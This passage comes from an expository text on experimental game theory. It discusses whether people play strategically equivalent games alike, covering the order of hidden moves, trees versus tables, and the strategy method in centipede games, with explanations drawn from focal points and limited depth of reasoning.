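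The game with T, M and B does not meet this condition, because T stands for two complete strategies in the second tree while M and B stand for one each. But the model still predicts the same play in both trees. A random player 1 chooses M and B equally often in either tree, so player 2 is indifferent between L and R and, in Battigalli's version, chooses each with equal probability. M then gives player 1 an average of 1.5, and player 1 takes T at every level above the lowest. Sequential equilibrium allows T in the first tree but not in the second. Whether merging player 1's moves changes the predicted play therefore depends on the theory, even though player 1's plans and player 2's information stay the same.

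## Do people play equivalent trees alike?

Theories of play differ on whether redrawing a game changes what players do. Experimenters can test this by having people play two versions of a game that are equivalent under some notion. The versions may differ in who moves first when players can't see each other's moves, in whether players see a tree or a table, or in whether they decide step by step or state a plan beforehand.

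### Knowing who moved first

Thompson's rule, behavioural equivalence and Bonanno's set-theoretic form all allow interchange, so games that differ only in the order of hidden moves are equivalent under all three.

Experimenters often test this with the battle of the sexes, in which two people want their choices to match but disagree about which match is better. *Order of Play in Strategically Equivalent Games in Extensive Form* (Rapoport, 1997) begins with this version, with the row player's payoff listed first.

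| | Ben: left | Ben: right |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: top | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ana: bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 5 |

If Ana moves first and Ben sees her move, she picks "top" and he follows with "left". If he can't see her move, he learns nothing about her choice from her moving first, but both may still feel that the first mover's favourite outcome is the natural one to coordinate on. Li (2007), in *Are there timing effects in coordination game experiments?*, credits the first studies of timing in such games to Rapoport and to Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993), in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*.

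Rapoport used games with more than two players because the effect of order might be too obvious with two. In the simplest game, 36 students played in groups of three that changed after every trial. Each student chose a, b or c. If all three choices matched, one player earned $10, another $6 and the third $2, with each option giving the $10 to a different player. Otherwise, all three earned nothing.

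In 20 of the trials, the students knew the order of moves but not the earlier choices. They chose the first mover's favourite 61% of the time in the first ten trials and 64% in the last ten, compared with 33% expected by chance. The student moving last chose it almost as often as the one moving first (59% and 66%). Fourteen of the 36 students chose it in at least 17 of the 20 trials, while others seemed to ignore the order. Rapoport also ran simultaneous trials but doesn't report their results, so these rates can only be compared with chance.

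In another experiment, 45 students in groups of five took turns requesting points from a common pool. If the requests added up to no more than the pool, everyone received what they asked for; otherwise, nobody received anything. Each student knew their position in the order but not what anyone else had requested.

| Size of the pool | 1st player | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
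| exactly 500 | 95 | 92 | 88 | 81 | 85 |
| anywhere from 250 to 750 | 139 | 110 | 106 | 113 | 102 |
| anywhere from 0 to 1,000 | 182 | 164 | 154 | 117 | 121 |

The decline in average requests is statistically significant for the two uncertain pools but not for the fixed one. An earlier study used the same procedure but let players see the previous requests. The average request over all three pools then fell from 172 for the first player to 102 for the fifth, compared with 139 to 102 when requests were hidden. Knowing the order therefore had an effect similar to, but weaker than, seeing the moves.

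The effect was also weak in a seven-player game in which each player either contributed to a common good or kept their money. Everyone received a bonus if at least four contributed. If players could see earlier choices, the first three could safely keep their money and leave the last four to contribute. Rapoport had 70 students play without seeing earlier choices, each sometimes early in the order and sometimes late. They contributed in 19% of decisions in the first three positions and 39% in the last three. But when students changed between an early and a late position, they made the same choice in 92 of 140 cases. They switched in the predicted direction in 39 cases and the opposite direction in nine.

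Weber, Camerer and Knez (2004), in *Timing and Virtual Observability in Ultimatum Bargaining and “Weak Link” Coordination Games*, looked for timing effects in a game where the first mover has no favourite outcome of their own. In the weak-link game, three players each choose an effort from 1 to 7, and each receives

0.6 + 0.2 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.1 × (own effort).

Everyone does best if all choose 7, but a player who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 gets only 0.1. Weber and colleagues found that the timing of hidden moves affected play in this game and in ultimatum bargaining, where one player proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. They judged neither effect to be substantial.

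Li reproduced the weak-link result, with average effort about one level higher when players moved in a known order. The groups stayed together for ten rounds, the same person always moved first, and everyone learned the results of each round. Li argues that the first mover could lead by example, since the others could see a high effort in one round before the next began. When groups changed every round, average effort started at 3.3 and fell to about 1.2.

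That comparison is weak, because it involved only nine people and Li reports no simultaneous version with changing groups. Effort might have collapsed in that version too. Li's second test, which includes both versions, had 42 people play a two-person game with a safe choice and a risky one that paid more if both players chose it. They took the risky choice 21% of the time when they moved in a known order and 23% when they moved simultaneously. However, the rates in the two simultaneous sessions were 8% and 41%, so a test of this size could easily have missed a moderate effect.

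### A tree or a table

Schotter, Weigelt and Wilson (1994), in *A Laboratory Investigation of Multiperson Rationality and Presentation Effects*, studied threats like the incumbent's threat to fight by giving people two-person games either as trees or as tables. People were much more likely to use and fear threats that were not credible when the game had one stage than when it had several. To the researchers' surprise, the differences were greatest in the simplest games, where one would expect the equivalence of the two presentations to be easiest to notice.

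Cooper and Van Huyck (2003), in *Evidence on the equivalence of the strategic and extensive form representation of games*, also found systematic differences between how people play trees and tables. They used trees with perfect information in which each of two players has two strategies. In any such tree, the second player moves after only one of the first player's moves, as in the observed-entry game, because responding to both would give the second player four strategies. When people play from the table, they move simultaneously, as in hidden entry. The differences are therefore nearly direct evidence that people play the two entry games differently.

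Switching from a tree to a table can change both how the game looks and what the players see before they move. Muller and Sadanand (2003) varied the two separately in *Order of Play, Forward Induction, and Presentation Effects in Two-Person Games*. Their 120 participants played 1,800 one-shot games, shown as trees or tables, with moves that were simultaneous, sequential but hidden, or sequential and visible.

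Knowing the order of hidden moves brought people's choices closer to those made when the moves were visible, especially in the simpler games shown as tables. The form of presentation also had a strong, separate effect. Showing the game as a tree seemed to make people think sequentially even when they moved simultaneously. Part of the difference between tree and table therefore comes from the picture, which no equivalence notion in game theory treats as part of the game.

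### Deciding step by step or stating a plan

Experimenters often use the strategy method, introduced by Reinhard Selten in 1967, in which participants state a complete plan instead of making each decision when it arises. This shows what people would do in situations that live play rarely reaches. The usual justification for the method is that games with the same reduced strategic form have the same equilibrium outcomes.

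In 2011, Jordi Brandts and Gary Charness surveyed 29 comparisons of the strategy method with live play. According to *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), 16 showed no difference, four showed a difference and nine had mixed results. This variation led later researchers to ask when the method matters.

Many studies of this question use the centipede game, where passing can make both players better off if play continues long enough, but under backward induction the first player ends the game immediately. García-Pola, Iriberri and Kovářík (2020), in *Hot versus cold behavior in centipede games*, compared live play with written plans in four such games. Each player had up to three turns, so a written plan was a choice among four options.

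In two of the four games, people stopped significantly earlier in live play than in written plans. The total payoff grew as the game went on in one of these games and stayed constant in the other. These results are for the first round of live play, which is the fairest comparison because live players repeated a single game for ten rounds, whereas the others wrote plans for 16 different games. The online supplement to *Hot versus cold behavior in centipede games* reports probabilities of 0.02 and less than 0.01 that differences this large would arise by chance in these two games, and 0.93 and 0.68 in the other two. Over all ten rounds, only the game with a constant total shows a significant difference.

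Hu and colleagues separated reduced plans, which specify only when to stop, from full plans, which also specify what to do at later turns. The same participants played six centipede games live, by stating reduced plans, and by stating full plans.

In all six games, play ended later with reduced plans than with live play or full plans. Hu and colleagues found no significant difference between live play and full plans in five of the six. The instructions that the reduced strategic form omits as irrelevant therefore affected how people played.

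This evidence is more relevant to Thompson's rule than to behavioural equivalence. If the two players each commit to one of four reduced plans simultaneously, the game has 16 paths, while the centipede tree that García-Pola and colleagues used has seven, so the two are already different games under behavioural equivalence.

### Why the versions differ

A known order of moves may give players one of Schelling's focal points. In the battle of the sexes, moving first makes one player stand out, which draws attention to the coordinated outcome that player prefers. Asymmetries other than timing can have the same effect. Cooper and colleagues let one player choose between a certain payoff and playing the battle of the sexes. Turning down the payoff could signal what that player intended to do next, but they found only limited support for this explanation. Part of the option's effect came from only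 one player having it.

Another explanation is virtual observability, which means that people act as if later players could see the earlier moves. The first mover then picks whatever would be best if others could follow, and the others follow. This would explain a timing effect in the weak-link game, where no equilibrium belongs to the first mover in particular. It would also explain requests from an uncertain pool. If the pool can be anywhere from 0 to 1,000 and the total request is *r*, a player who requests *rᵢ* receives on average

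*rᵢ* × (1,000 − *r*) / 1,000.

Given the others' requests, this is greatest when *rᵢ* = 1,000 − *r*. The right-hand side is the same for everyone, so all five players should request the same amount, about 167. There are also equilibria in which the requests are so large that nobody can receive anything. Early movers still requested more, even though there is no unequal equilibrium division for a focal point to select.

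The fixed pool fits neither explanation well. Any division of exactly 500 points is an equilibrium, so the order of moves could have guided players to an unequal division, but it had no significant effect. Perhaps an equal split of 100 points each was already too obvious for the order to matter.

Live play can also reveal intentions. In 2000, Kevin McCabe, Vernon Smith and Michael LePore compared play in a tree and in its table, and found that people tried to cooperate more often in the tree. They proposed that people infer intentions from what others do. A player who sees someone give up a safe payoff can read this as trust and return the favour. In a table, players choose without seeing each other's moves, so they can only imagine this generosity.

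The best-supported explanation for the results in the centipede games is limited depth of reasoning. Players who choose at random stop early less often when they choose among reduced plans, so someone who expects such an opponent has more reason to pass. The cognitive hierarchy model therefore predicts that games end later with reduced plans, but that full plans and live play give the same results. This is close to what Hu and colleagues found.

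The model did not correctly predict the relative size of the differences. It fitted better once Hu and colleagues also assumed that people make mistakes, but less often make the ones that would lower their payoffs more.

Emotion does not explain the results of Hu and colleagues. If it did, people who state full plans and people who state reduced plans should both differ from those who play live, because both groups decide equally calmly. Emotion is a plausible cause in other games. For example, someone who has just received an insulting offer may reject it in anger, although they would have calmly planned to accept it.

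### Different games or mistaken players?

These results may mean that the versions are different games for the people who play them. Rapoport's three-person game supports this reading well, because players could gain by using the order of moves, which interchange removes. Suppose the order favours an option that would give you only $2, and each of the other two players chooses it with probability 0.63, the average in the experiment. If you choose it too, you earn an average of 0.63² × $2, or about 79 cents. If you choose your own favourite and the others divide their remaining choices evenly between the other two options, you earn an average of 0.185² × $10, or about 34 cents. So even the player whom the order treats worst does better by following it.

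More generally, limited reasoning may restrict what a player is able to do, as ignorance can. Game theorists already deny Ana the plan "name the hand that holds the coin" because she doesn't know which hand that is. A plan that nobody would ever find similarly gives a person little real control.

On the other reading, people make mistakes, and an equivalence of agency concerns what they could have done. Participants had the same options to pass or stop whether they played live or wrote plans. Tic-tac-toe and 3-to-15 are a stronger example. Most people would surely play 3-to-15 worse, at least until someone showed them the magic square, but the two trees match move for move. If every difference in behaviour counted as a difference between games, these would be different games, and so might two copies of the same game printed in different type sizes.

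This reading also answers the argument from ignorance. What Ana can see is part of the rules and applies to whoever takes her role, while reasoning ability varies from person to person. If reasoning ability were part of the game, chess would be a different game for a beginner and a grandmaster. Riggins and McPherson avoid this by putting skill in the model of the player.

In the three-person game, players in the simultaneous version were also numbered 1 to 3, and could have tacitly agreed on player 1's favourite. Perhaps the order of moves was just a more noticeable label. An experiment could test this by removing the order and giving one player in each group a badge that everyone knows about. If people chose the badge holder's favourite as often as they chose the first mover's, timing would have no special role, and interchange would remove only a label. If only the order had this effect,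 there would be a stronger case for treating it as part of the game. Li tried something similar in the weak-link game by calling players first, second and last while they chose simultaneously. The effect was as large as with real timing, which favours the label explanation, although these labels still refer to an order.

Testing experienced players could show why people play the two versions of the centipede games differently. Researchers could let people practise with both live play and reduced plans, show them how others behave in each, and explain that both versions offer the same ways of stopping. If the gap closed, it probably came from mistaken expectations about what other players would do. If it persisted among people with accurate expectations, the two versions would differ in some way that the reduced strategic form leaves out.

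Hidden and observed entry need a different test, because subgame perfection allows incumbents to plan to fight when entry is hidden but not when they can observe it. Subgame perfection would therefore lead us to expect the results of Schotter and colleagues, so the players were not necessarily making mistakes. Their choices would look more like mistakes if incumbents stopped planning to fight once they had seen that entrants sometimes enter by accident.

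People's behaviour can refute the claim that they play equivalent games alike, but not a definition of sameness that concerns only what players are able to do. Experimenters rely on that claim when they use the strategy method, which replaces live play with written plans. Battigalli makes the same point about theory, since whether the method is valid depends on how we think people choose and reason. In centipede games, the evidence so far favours asking for full plans, including instructions the player expects never to use.
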